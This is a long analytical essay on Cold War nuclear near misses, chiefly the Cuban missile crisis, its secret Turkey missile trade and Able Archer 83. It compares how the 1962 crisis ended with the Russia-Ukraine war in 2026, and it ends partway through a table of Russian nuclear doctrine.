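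About an hour after Maultsby strayed, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 and killed him. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that brought down a U-2. Hellman writes that Kennedy infuriated the military by holding back. His decision is the best evidence from the crisis of how a leader would react to an incident. If he had kept to the plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev would have faced the same pressure to respond.

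### Nuclear weapons waiting for an invasion

Besides the missiles Kennedy wanted removed, Soviet forces in Cuba had roughly a hundred non-strategic nuclear warheads, most of them for short-range cruise missiles that could hit a landing force. The Americans who recommended an invasion did not know this, and the public learnt of it only in 1992. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said the invaders "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire".

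Whether McNamara was right depends on who could release the weapons. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had the authority to use the shortest-range ones against a landing. Documents that surfaced later suggest that Pliyev's authority was more limited. In September 1962 the Soviet general staff drafted an order that would have given him this authority if he lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister did not sign it. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it expressly forbade him to use them without permission. McNamara's "almost surely" is therefore too strong as a description of Pliyev's orders. It could still be right about what Soviet officers would have done under heavy bombing and out of touch with Moscow, but no existing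 evidence can settle that.

Of the routes to nuclear war in 1962, a US attack on Cuba needed the least bad luck. If Kennedy had simply taken his military chiefs' advice, it could have led to nuclear use without any submarine captain panicking. Hellman recalls that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and that one version of Kennedy's televised speech announced that the air force had already attacked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still called air attack and invasion the best course on 28 October. On 16 November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, they told Kennedy that their forces were in an "optimum posture" to carry out such an attack. Castro, who expected an invasion, had urged Khrushchev to strike the United States first.

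### The Okinawa launch order

In *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), a Kyodo news agency report, former American airman John Bordne described a much more direct brush with nuclear war. He said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 his crew on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule, received a coded order to launch nuclear cruise missiles. The codes matched at all three stages of checking. But only one of the crew's four missiles had a target in Russia, and American forces had not gone to the highest state of alert, which should have come before any launch. The launch officer grew suspicious, halted the procedure and learned that the order was a mistake.

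One other veteran confirmed this to Kyodo, on condition of anonymity. The others interviewed remembered the tension of the crisis but had no direct knowledge of a launch order. Aaron Tovish then told the story at greater length in *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015), with the caution "if borne out as true". He had interviewed Bordne for three hours, read a chapter of his unpublished memoir and exchanged more than fifty emails with him, so all of this material comes from Bordne.

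Other missile veterans were unconvinced. Joe Perkins, the head of a veterans' association, wrote in an email to a reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that he had asked the members most likely to know and that none believed Bordne's story (Perkins and Tritten, 2015). *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) gives the fullest rebuttal. Mindling had worked on the same type of missile and had left the story out of a book on the subject because he could not corroborate it. He found no record that forces in the Pacific had reached the alert level Bordne described. A former launch officer on Okinawa told him that crews there had no launch keys and did not know their targets.

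These objections make Bordne a less credible witness, but they do not quite settle the matter, because Mindling served in Germany and his launch officer did not arrive on Okinawa until 1965. Mindling also allows that something out of the ordinary may have happened during the shift. Until someone finds a log, a copy of the order or a second witness willing to be named, the Okinawa account adds very little to the case that 1962 was dangerous.

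### The odds that participants gave

Kennedy and three of his advisers sat in the same meetings but judged the danger very differently. Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at about one in a hundred. Hellman also cites Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who said that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", and McNamara, who remembered thinking that he might not live out the week.

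The two estimates differ partly because Kennedy spoke of war and Bundy of nuclear war. Both could be right if a war over Cuba had only a 2% or 3% chance of becoming nuclear. That is hard to believe, because the Soviets had a hundred warheads in Cuba for use against an invasion, so the two men probably did disagree about the danger of nuclear war. Bundy explained his view in 1989, in the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. He thought the risk was greater than at any time before or since, but still fairly small, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would mean. A recent conference in Moscow had not fundamentally changed his view, but the news about the battlefield warheads and B-59 came later.

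Kennedy's and Bundy's figures express how strongly each man believed something, and neither rests on measurement. One can check a weather forecaster's figures by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. But Kennedy and Bundy went through only one such crisis, and its peaceful end does little to show whose estimate was better, because Bundy's figure made peace the likelier outcome and Kennedy's gave it at least an even chance.

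Research on present-day officials gives some reason to distrust both estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or accepting claims that turn out to be untrue. Overconfidence is the greater concern with Bundy's estimate, which amounts to near certainty that there would be no nuclear exchange, while false positives are the greater concern with Kennedy's. Both men also had reputations at stake. Kennedy's high estimate of the risk could make the peaceful outcome look like a greater achievement, and Bundy's low one could suggest that the people in charge knew what they were doing.

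Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were between one in three and even was one participant's opinion, as a colleague remembered it. The Harvard Gazette (2007) later attributed those odds to "historians" judging in hindsight, which would lead a reader to think that scholars had reached them by studying the archives.

### Three uncertain steps

It helps to break a near miss into steps. For B-59 to have led to all-out nuclear war, the crew had to fire the torpedo, the Americans had to reply with nuclear weapons, and the fighting then had to spread to strikes on the two countries' homelands. (A nuclear torpedo fired at American ships would already count as great-power nuclear war, but people who call B-59 a near miss usually have something far larger in mind.) The chance of the whole sequence is:

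P(all-out war) = P(torpedo fired) × P(nuclear reply, if fired) × P(spread to homelands, if there is a reply)

Suppose the evidence allows each of these three probabilities to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. If all three are 0.1, their product is 0.001, or one in a thousand. If all three are 0.5, it is 0.125, or one in eight. The highest result is 125 times the lowest, even though each estimate is within the range the evidence allows.

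Even if Russian documents showed that Hellman's 25% figure for the submarine was exactly right, the overall estimate would still range from 0.25% to 6.25%, because the other two steps depend on what Kennedy and Khrushchev would have done after a nuclear attack at sea. Bundy believed that leaders could step back from the brink even after nuclear war had begun, so he would have given the last step a low probability. Someone who expects any nuclear use to spread would put that probability near 1, above the range assumed for it.

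The crisis contained several episodes of this kind, and their risks add up. Four independent chains with the same range would give a total between 0.4% and 41%, which includes both Bundy's estimate and the lower end of Kennedy's. But the chains were not independent, because each ended with the same two leaders. If Kennedy would let one incident pass without escalating, he would probably have done the same with another, and if he wouldn't, several of the chains were more dangerous at once.

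### Luck or restraint

Historians disagree about whether luck or skilled statecraft ended the crisis peacefully, as the Harvard Gazette noted. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines how complex military organisations produce accidents. In *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), the historian Martin Sherwin gives luck and Arkhipov much of the credit for the peaceful outcome. Benoît Pelopidas warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in leaders' ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous.

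The argument that luck prevented war starts from the fact that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was in full control. No politician ordered Maultsby's detour, the shooting down of Anderson or the grenades dropped on B-59. *The Two Faces of American Power* (Deinema and Leydesdorff, 2009) traces most of the dangerous incidents to the actions and routines of the two militaries. People who credit statecraft with preventing war can accept all of this.

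The claim that at least one incident stopped short of nuclear use by chance is more open to dispute. The case for chance is that Arkhipov, as chief of staff for the whole brigade, could have sailed in a different submarine, and that a blocked stairway helped to delay Savitsky, if Ketov was right. The counterargument is that navies put senior officers on board and require more than one man to agree to a launch because they know that captains can panic. If those precautions worked, chance was only part of the reason. It is hard to tell how strong they were on B-59 while the Russian files on the operation stay closed.

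The argument from luck also holds only if the torpedo would have led to a wider war. Those who credit the leaders' restraint have their strongest case here, and it starts from what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted. The historian Michael Dobbs, interviewed for WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008), concluded that the two men were "pretty much on the same side", above all in the last days. A reporter who had covered the crisis in Washington made a similar point in Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* (2002), calling the Soviets "rational rivals who valued life". Both leaders' actions on 27 and 28 October support this view. The earlier months fit it less well, since Khrushchev had taken an enormous gamble by sending the missiles in secret, and Kennedy at first leaned towards bombing them.

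Defenders of restraint also argue that the leaders would have tolerated an incident without escalating, because each knew that the other did not control everything. Deinema and Leydesdorff agree that this awareness helped to contain the incidents that did occur. Kennedy's response to Anderson's death and the Soviet response to Maultsby are strong evidence for this. But these were small incidents. A nuclear torpedo could have killed hundreds or thousands of American sailors. Kennedy would then have had to hold back after the first nuclear attack on American forces, when his military chiefs were already furious and messages to Moscow took hours. He might have done so, but his response to the death of one pilot is too little evidence to be sure.

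The two sides are mostly talking about different steps. Luck matters most to whether someone fires first, and restraint to what follows, so a person can believe in both. Dobbs (2008) himself looked for the real danger outside the two leaders' decisions. Restraint can also fail. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, count a leader's loss of self-control under great strain as a source of risk, along with accidents.

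The word "luck" causes some of the trouble. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in War* uses it to mean contingency, or that things could have gone otherwise. In that sense it was also lucky that the decision about Anderson's plane belonged to Kennedy and not to one of the advisers who wanted to bomb. It is more useful to ask how much would have had to change for each episode to end differently. In Anderson's case very little would have had to change, since Kennedy only had to keep to a plan he had approved four days before.

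### Able Archer 1983

Dudin counts the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 among the moments more dangerous than the present. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed an imaginary war that ended with the alliance launching an all-out nuclear attack. The exercise involved no shots, stray aircraft or frightened captains, so it was a near miss only if Soviet leaders believed it was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

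*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) traces the story of a Soviet war scare during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, to one person. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said he had seen telegrams on 8 or 9 November suggesting that Moscow feared the countdown to war had begun. Four books published between 1988 and 1995 tell the story, and all draw on his memory. He also smuggled out documents about RYaN, a Soviet-bloc intelligence project for detecting a surprise nuclear attack, but none of them links RYaN to the exercise.

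Gordievsky has some support. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert during the exercise and recommended that the Americans not raise theirs. He later became convinced that the world had narrowly avoided war. His complaint led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body, to review the episode. The board concluded in 1990 that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, but said it was difficult to gauge how concerned the Soviets had been. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive holds much more firmly that the Soviets were actively preparing for a surprise attack. American intelligence, however, had judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

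Miles found in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact states that RYaN was little more than a research project in 1983, and that the Pact's observers had watched the Able Archer exercise fairly calmly. He notes that historians who have used the most Eastern material tend to see the least danger. Soviet officials who wrote at length about those years do not mention the exercise in their memoirs. Several Russian accounts describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the gravest moment since 1962.

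The KGB's archives remain closed, so Miles could have missed a short-lived panic among Soviet leaders. But those who believe there was one have to explain why so many talkative memoirists left it out. Torigian (2021) opened his review of Miles's work, *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, by observing that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are not accurate. On the evidence now available, Able Archer was probably not a close call, and it does not belong beside October 1962 among the most dangerous moments.

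### What the archives changed

Until the late 1980s, most of what outsiders knew about the Cuban crisis came from American participants and papers. Soviet, Cuban and American veterans then began meeting at conferences, and some Soviet documents followed. The existence of the battlefield warheads became public after thirty years. Orlov's story of B-59 first appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1995, and most people outside Russia heard of it at a conference in Havana in 2002. These disclosures made the crisis look more dangerous than Bundy had thought, because they concerned weapons and officers that nobody in Washington had taken into account.

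Other disclosures were more reassuring. They showed that Kennedy had secretly made a concession over the missiles in Turkey and that Moscow had forbidden Pliyev to use nuclear weapons on his own authority. They also led Dobbs to see the two leaders as nearly on the same side. Evidence from the Eastern archives about 1983 was almost entirely reassuring.

If a comparable incident took place in 2022 and stayed secret for thirty or forty years, the public would not hear of it until between 2052 and 2062. Officials with access to secret intelligence may not know everything either. The Soviet submarine commanders left what had happened on B-59 out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962, so their own government may have known no more about it than the Americans did.

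Officers have good reason to hide dangerous mistakes, and outsiders probably undercount them. But a frightening story from one source can also circulate for decades before anyone checks it against the other side's files. Because disclosures have both raised and lowered estimates of danger, it is better to allow for a wider range of possibilities today than to raise the estimate in advance. To judge whether the night in November 2026 when Russian missiles fell in Poland was a near miss, one would need to know what orders the Russian crews had and what Russian and NATO commanders thought was happening.

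## How the 1962 crisis ended, and whether that way out exists now

Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. Most people did not know about the secret promise for more than twenty-five years, so their ideas about how to survive a nuclear crisis were based on half of the settlement.

### Two letters and a visit

Khrushchev's first letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 9.43 a.m. Washington time on Friday 26 October. The Americans took more than eleven hours to translate it and get it to the White House, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John Scali Has Lunch With a Soviet Spy*. Khrushchev wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba or support an invasion, Cuba would no longer need Soviet military specialists. The offer was vague, but it resembled one that Alexander Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence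 officer in Washington, had made to the television reporter John Scali over lunch that day. The White House assumed that Feklisov was speaking for Khrushchev. Historians who later saw Soviet files concluded that he was acting on his own.

The second letter, which Radio Moscow broadcast on Saturday morning, added the demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were already obsolete, and American officials had discussed removing them before the crisis. But Kennedy's advisers thought giving them up under Soviet pressure would be a disaster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they expected it to shake NATO allies' confidence and weaken American deterrence. Kennedy was more willing than his advisers to trade the missiles away.

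That evening Kennedy replied with a formal letter and a private message. The letter accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first message and did not mention Turkey. Kennedy then met eight advisers in his office, where the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, suggested telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey once the crisis was over. Robert Kennedy was to deliver the message in person. The nine men agreed to tell no one else.

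*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) describes a clear offer. According to the cable, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey and needed four or five months, but could say nothing in public because an announcement would tear NATO apart. Robert Kennedy wrote in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) that he had ruled out any deal. Someone later crossed out the memorandum's sentence mentioning four or five months.

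Dobrynin's version is more credible. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, admitted in 1989 that the diary behind it was "very explicit" about the trade and that he had cut those references. On 30 October 1962, Robert Kennedy also returned a private letter in which Khrushchev tried to put the arrangement in writing. He told Dobrynin that such a letter could ruin his career if it became public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022).

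Robert Kennedy coupled the offer with a threat that the United States would bomb the missile sites if it had to, and he said he wanted an answer the next day. But he also said that the Soviet Union would undoubtedly hit back somewhere in Europe. In a commentary reproduced by the National Security Archive, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that this admission makes little sense as part of a pure threat, because he was revealing how much the Americans stood to lose from an attack. They think he was asking for Soviet help in avoiding one. His remark that some American generals were "itching for a fight" supports their reading, though he may also have meant it to frighten Khrushchev.

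It is hard to say how much the promise about Turkey mattered. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that Dobrynin's report arrived while the Soviet leadership was already meeting to agree on a reply, and that Khrushchev seemed ready to retreat. If Troyanovsky remembered correctly, the promise made the decision easier to accept but may not have caused it.

Kennedy had a further plan in case Khrushchev refused. Rusk revealed in 1987 that the president had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official. On a signal from Washington, Cordier would have passed it to U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, who would have proposed removing both sets of missiles as if the idea were his own. Kennedy could then have accepted a UN proposal instead of a Soviet demand.

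The signal never came. The Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* reported that the plan astonished Kennedy's other former advisers. Rusk said the plan was only one of several options, which included tightening the blockade. Cordier had died in 1975, so the story depends heavily on Rusk's memory.

### The allies they left out

Khrushchev did not consult Castro before announcing the withdrawal. Castro responded with five demands, including an end to the American embargo and to raids by Cuban exiles, and he refused to admit UN inspectors. Khrushchev had promised to leave Castro the Soviet bombers and the nearly one hundred non-strategic nuclear warheads in Cuba. The Americans then insisted that the bombers leave as well, and Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev sent to Havana to calm Castro, decided that leaving the warheads there would be a dangerous mistake.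 The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes the historian Svetlana Savranskaya as saying that the Soviets now faced their own Cuban missile crisis.

They could overrule Castro because Soviet troops held the weapons. He learned of the Turkish part of the bargain only in the spring of 1963, when Khrushchev accidentally revealed it while reading a document aloud to him in Moscow.

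The Turks did not know about the bargain either. Washington told them it was replacing the outdated Jupiters with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean. In December 1962 the Turkish defence minister complained to Robert McNamara that the change would leave his country in "aloneness", as Burr and Nuti report in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The United States removed the Jupiters in April 1963.

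Kennedy made his public promise not to invade Cuba conditional on inspections, which Castro refused, so it never became a formal commitment, although later presidents kept to it in practice. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, President Trump warned that Cuba could be next, according to the Associated Press' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). In May, CIA director John Ratcliffe went to Havana to deliver Trump's warning of military action. Anyone in Kyiv or Moscow who is offered an American security promise today has reason to ask how long it will last.

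### Lessons from half a bargain

Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, Kennedy telephoned three former presidents and misled them about how the crisis had ended. According to History News Network, he told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" over Turkey. In December the Saturday Evening Post published an inside account in which Rusk said that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other side had just blinked. The article also accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, of wanting another Munich because he had favoured trading bases. Kennedy had added the line about Munich to the draft himself, although he had by then secretly taken Stevenson's advice, as Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) points out.

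The Pentagon studied the crisis two weeks after it ended, without knowing about the trade. It called the crisis "a controlled conflict" and credited the outcome to the American threat of serious military action. Khrushchev also hid the trade from an ally. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that the Soviet Union had won and that he had dropped the demand about Turkey.

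Some outsiders guessed correctly that there had been a deal over the Jupiters. Burr and Nuti write that when Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, spoke to Italian leaders in January 1963, almost all of them believed it. But McNamara and Rusk denied it to Congress, and no outsider could prove it.

Leslie Gelb, a former American official, argued that the myth of a victory without concessions made it harder for later presidents to compromise. He gave Iran and Afghanistan as examples in *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an interview with Gwertzman. Dobbs recalls that the military historian Eliot Cohen argued that the crisis gave the men around Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson a hubris that helped lead them into Vietnam.

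The secret can explain only part of that. Johnson, then vice-president, was not told about the trade, but McNamara, Rusk and McGeorge Bundy were in the room when Kennedy agreed to it, and all three later advised Johnson to escalate in Vietnam. They knew Kennedy had made a concession, so any overconfidence they had must have come from something else, such as the belief that they could manage threats precisely. Gelb's claim is more convincing for politicians and voters, who had only the public story. Historians have since largely abandoned that story, and Morgan (2023) calls the result "a dangerous draw" in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

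### Naryshkin's comparison

Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, brought up the settlement on 4 September 2026 at a meeting of security chiefs from former Soviet republics. He said history offered only a few examples of countries safely leaving a spiral of escalation, and that one of the clearest was 1962, when the two powers averted nuclear war through mutual concessions. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, he then said there were grounds to doubt that the modern West, "especially" Europe, still had statesmen capable of such steps.

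Naryshkin's history is more accurate than the version Americans learned for decades, but he applied its lesson to only one side. Khrushchev made the larger concession in 1962 by bringing home forces he had sent abroad. In the remarks the agency published, Naryshkin named nothing that Russia might give up. His emphasis on Europe also suited Moscow, which was dealing directly with Washington. The next day, news agencies reported that Putin had received Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner at the Kremlin.

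The crisis arguably ended peacefully because both leaders feared war, controlled their forces, had something to trade and could talk in private. If one of those conditions is missing now, a similar crisis might end worse.

Fear is the hardest factor to judge. Khrushchev told Novotný that he had been "completely aghast" at Castro's suggestion to fire the missiles if the Americans attacked, because millions would die. Today's leaders have also avoided a direct war between Russia and NATO. But in 1962 each day of delay made war more likely. Putin can be just as afraid of fighting NATO and still believe that continuing to fight in Ukraine will help him.

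Ratcliffe described him in much this way on 5 December 2026. He said the war was close to a stalemate, with 700,000 Russians dead and 1.5 million wounded, and that Putin was willing to impose losses on his country that no other leader would accept. He expected Putin to wait and see whether Ukraine could get through another winter before considering diplomacy. This is an American official's opinion of an adversary, but if Ratcliffe is right, Putin does not share the urgency that drove both leaders in 1962, when Robert Kennedy kept telling Dobrynin that there was very little time.

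Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events in 1962, as the incidents of 27 October showed. But Khrushchev could order his troops to pack up the missiles, and they did. Putin can give a similar order to Russian forces in Ukraine. Trump can withhold weapons and intelligence from Ukraine, but he does not command its army, so any settlement needs Zelensky's agreement. Khrushchev was able to settle without Castro's agreement.

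The biggest difference is what the two sides could trade. Kennedy gave up missiles he no longer wanted and replaced them with better ones on submarines, whereas Russia and Ukraine are fighting over land where people live. Ynetnews' *Putin meets Witkoff and Kushner in Moscow* (2026) reported that the two sides were far apart on territory and that negotiations had been stalled since February. A government also cannot hide a new border the way it can hide its reasons for withdrawing old missiles, and Ukraine's constitution requires a referendum on any change to the country's territory.

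Negotiators could settle some lesser issues quietly, such as where NATO bases long-range missiles or when sanctions end. But Ukraine has reason to distrust Russian promises. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia pledged to respect its borders but later invaded.

### Many channels, little privacy

The eleven-hour delay of Khrushchev's letter persuaded both governments that they needed a faster connection. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. It was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, because written messages left less room for misunderstanding and gave translators time. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their navies were doing in the Mediterranean. A modernized version of the line still exists, though the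 Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in November 2024 that it was not then in use.

Trump and Putin can also speak by telephone, and their envoys meet often. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. Afterwards the head of the Russian delegation said the sides had moved closer to peace, and a Ukrainian negotiator spoke of "good momentum" towards an agreement by the New Year, according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner arrive in Moscow for talks with Putin* (2026). Trump's envoys Witkoff and Kushner then flew to Moscow. Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026) reports that they met the British, German and French national security advisers in Washington in early December, and that Witkoff called the talks "productive".

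Ratcliffe's forecast, made a day after that report, was much gloomier. The negotiators had reasons to sound hopeful, since each wanted to avoid blame for a failure. In private, Russian officials mocked the envoys' inexperience and eagerness to please Putin, and doubted that they could produce results, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Kremlin Insiders Question Witkoff and Kushner* (2026).

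These talks are more public than Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin was. Russian state media advertised live coverage of Putin receiving the envoys in November (Sputnik, *Putin Thanks Trump for Facilitating Russia-Ukraine Contacts During Kremlin Meeting*, 2026). Confidential conversations also leak. In November 2025 the press obtained a transcript of a call between Witkoff and Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov. If either president wanted to make a concession he could later deny, he would have to doubt that nine people on each side could keep it secret today.

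Ratcliffe's visit to Moscow in August 2026 came closer to the 1962 model. He said he went to correct the rosy reports Putin might be getting from subordinates. According to Teige (2026), in *The CIA's Winter Forecast for Ukraine*, the Associated Press says he met Putin, but Peskov denied it at the time. The denial proves little, since governments also deny secret meetings that did happen. The message matters more than whether they met. Ratcliffe says he brought an assessment of the war, while Robert Kennedy had brought an offer, a threat and a request for an answer by the next day.

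A settlement like that of 1962 is therefore unlikely to end the war in Ukraine, but it might work for a sudden clash between Russia and NATO. If a Russian missile killed people in Poland, or an Estonian ship collided with a Russian one, neither side would have to give up territory to keep the incident from escalating. Moscow could privately admit a mistake and offer compensation, and NATO could limit its response. The three missiles that landed in Poland in November led to protests and patrols but no military retaliation. However, NATO has 32 members, so it would find it harder than Kennedy did to keep a bargain secret.

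### Berlin, the Ussuri and Kashmir

Other crises ended without all four conditions. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its people from leaving through West Berlin. President Kennedy disliked the wall but left it standing because the Western powers kept their place in the city. In October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie for about sixteen hours. Robert Kennedy later said he had asked Khrushchev, through the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov, to withdraw first. The Soviet tanks pulled back, and the American ones followed. Each side could retreat without giving up anything important, and they left the city's status unsettled for another decade.

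The Sino-Soviet conflict of 1969 began much less favourably. In March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and dozens of men died in the fighting that month. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, the operator in Beijing refused to connect him. Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. The tension began to ease in September, after Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport and they agreed to negotiate. Even so, China's leaders evacuated the capital in October. The two countries made no trade like the one over Turkey, and they did not sign a general agreement on the eastern border until 1991.

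India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The fighting stopped on 10 May, when a senior Pakistani officer telephoned his Indian counterpart. Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it themselves. Both countries claimed success without conceding anything over Kashmir.

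Outside mediation may have helped in 1962. However, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley has found that mediation tends to reduce conflict in the short run but produce more fragile settlements later, according to a summary of his work by the research firm NSI (2024). This is a reason for caution about an American-brokered peace in Ukraine.

### What the crisis dataset shows

The main collection of such cases is the International Crisis Behavior dataset. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007) records how each crisis began, how governments managed it and how it ended. By a common count, only about twenty of the crises had nuclear-armed states on both sides, and none of those led to the use of nuclear weapons. Some ended with one side getting most of what it wanted, some ended in compromise, and others faded without agreement.

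Researchers have mostly used the data to ask whether nuclear weapons help a state win. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald observe that the answers range from no effect to a substantial one, depending on which cases researchers include and how they code them. They argue that nuclear crises differ in kind, with the danger depending on how strongly each side is tempted to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. If they are right, an average over all twenty crises is a poor guide to any particular one. In a published exchange with them, *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), Green, Long and colleagues accepted the basic idea but proposed a different way of sorting the cases.

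The Cuban crisis shows how much such coding can depend on the source. A researcher who relied on American statements from 1963 would record an American victory, one who believed what Khrushchev told Novotný would record a Soviet victory, and one who had read Dobrynin's cable would record a compromise. Some of the other crises may also have ended on terms that are still secret.

### Learning only from peaceful endings

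All these crises ended without nuclear war, so their endings alone cannot show which conditions prevented it. To learn whether private channels make nuclear war less likely, one would compare how often it happened in crises with and without them, but it has never happened in either group.

A small calculation shows how little twenty peaceful endings reveal. Suppose that ten crises had a private channel and ten did not. On one theory, a channel halves the risk of nuclear war, from 10% to 5% per crisis. On the other, channels make no difference and the risk is always 7.5%. The chance that all twenty end peacefully is:

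If channels halve the risk: 0.95¹⁰ × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.209

If channels make no difference: 0.925²⁰ ≈ 0.210

Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one theory over the other. Here it is about 0.99, so twenty peaceful endings would hardly change anyone's mind. The same applies to fear, control and having something to trade. (Survivorship, the fact that a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody to study it, is a further problem.)

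A private channel and a trade are not essential to avoiding nuclear war, since the Sino-Soviet conflict ended without one despite having neither. The two countries may have been lucky, though, and a working telephone line in March 1969 might have made them much safer.

Documents from inside a crisis are better evidence than a count of outcomes. The records of 27 October show that Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev something without being seen to do so. They also show that he asked for secrecy because he feared how NATO and American voters would react, and that this secrecy made his offer possible. It is less clear whether the offer changed Khrushchev's decision, since he also faced a threat of attack and may already have made up his mind.

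Crises that risked conventional war can also help show whether direct contact prevents war, because their outcomes vary. In July 1914 the German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged personal telegrams days before their countries went to war. In November 2021 President Biden sent William Burns, then CIA director, to Moscow to warn Putin against invading Ukraine. Burns spoke to Putin directly, and Russia invaded less than four months later. The comparison is imperfect, because leaders who expect a nuclear war may behave more cautiously than these men did. Even so, it is a good reason not to count Ratcliffe's visit or the envoys' meetings as evidence of safety unless they also change what Putin wants or what he expects to gain by waiting.

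## Doctrine, weapons and control then and now

Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Force posture covers where it keeps the weapons, how quickly crews could fire them and who can give the order. Either can change without the other. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact papers that surfaced in East Germany after reunification described exercises in which Soviet forces used them first, early in a war. China has made the same promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, and has kept to the wording while building hundreds of new warheads.

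A leader can rewrite a doctrine quickly and disregard it in a crisis, so new wording is weak evidence of what he would do. It can still affect the risk if opponents believe it, because they may become more careful or start to expect an attack. Posture is harder to fake because it takes money and years of work, and it determines how much damage a panicking officer could do. But it can also be ambiguous, since moving bombers to remote airfields protects them from an attack and also looks like preparation for one.

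### Three Russian texts

Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine covers defence as a whole and remains in force. In 2020 President Putin added a separate policy on nuclear deterrence, and on 19 November 2024 he replaced it with a new version. The official English translation is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The main conditions changed as follows.

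| | 2014 | 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with conventional weapons | When "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | The same | When it creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's help | No clause | No clause | Russia regards it as a joint attack by both |
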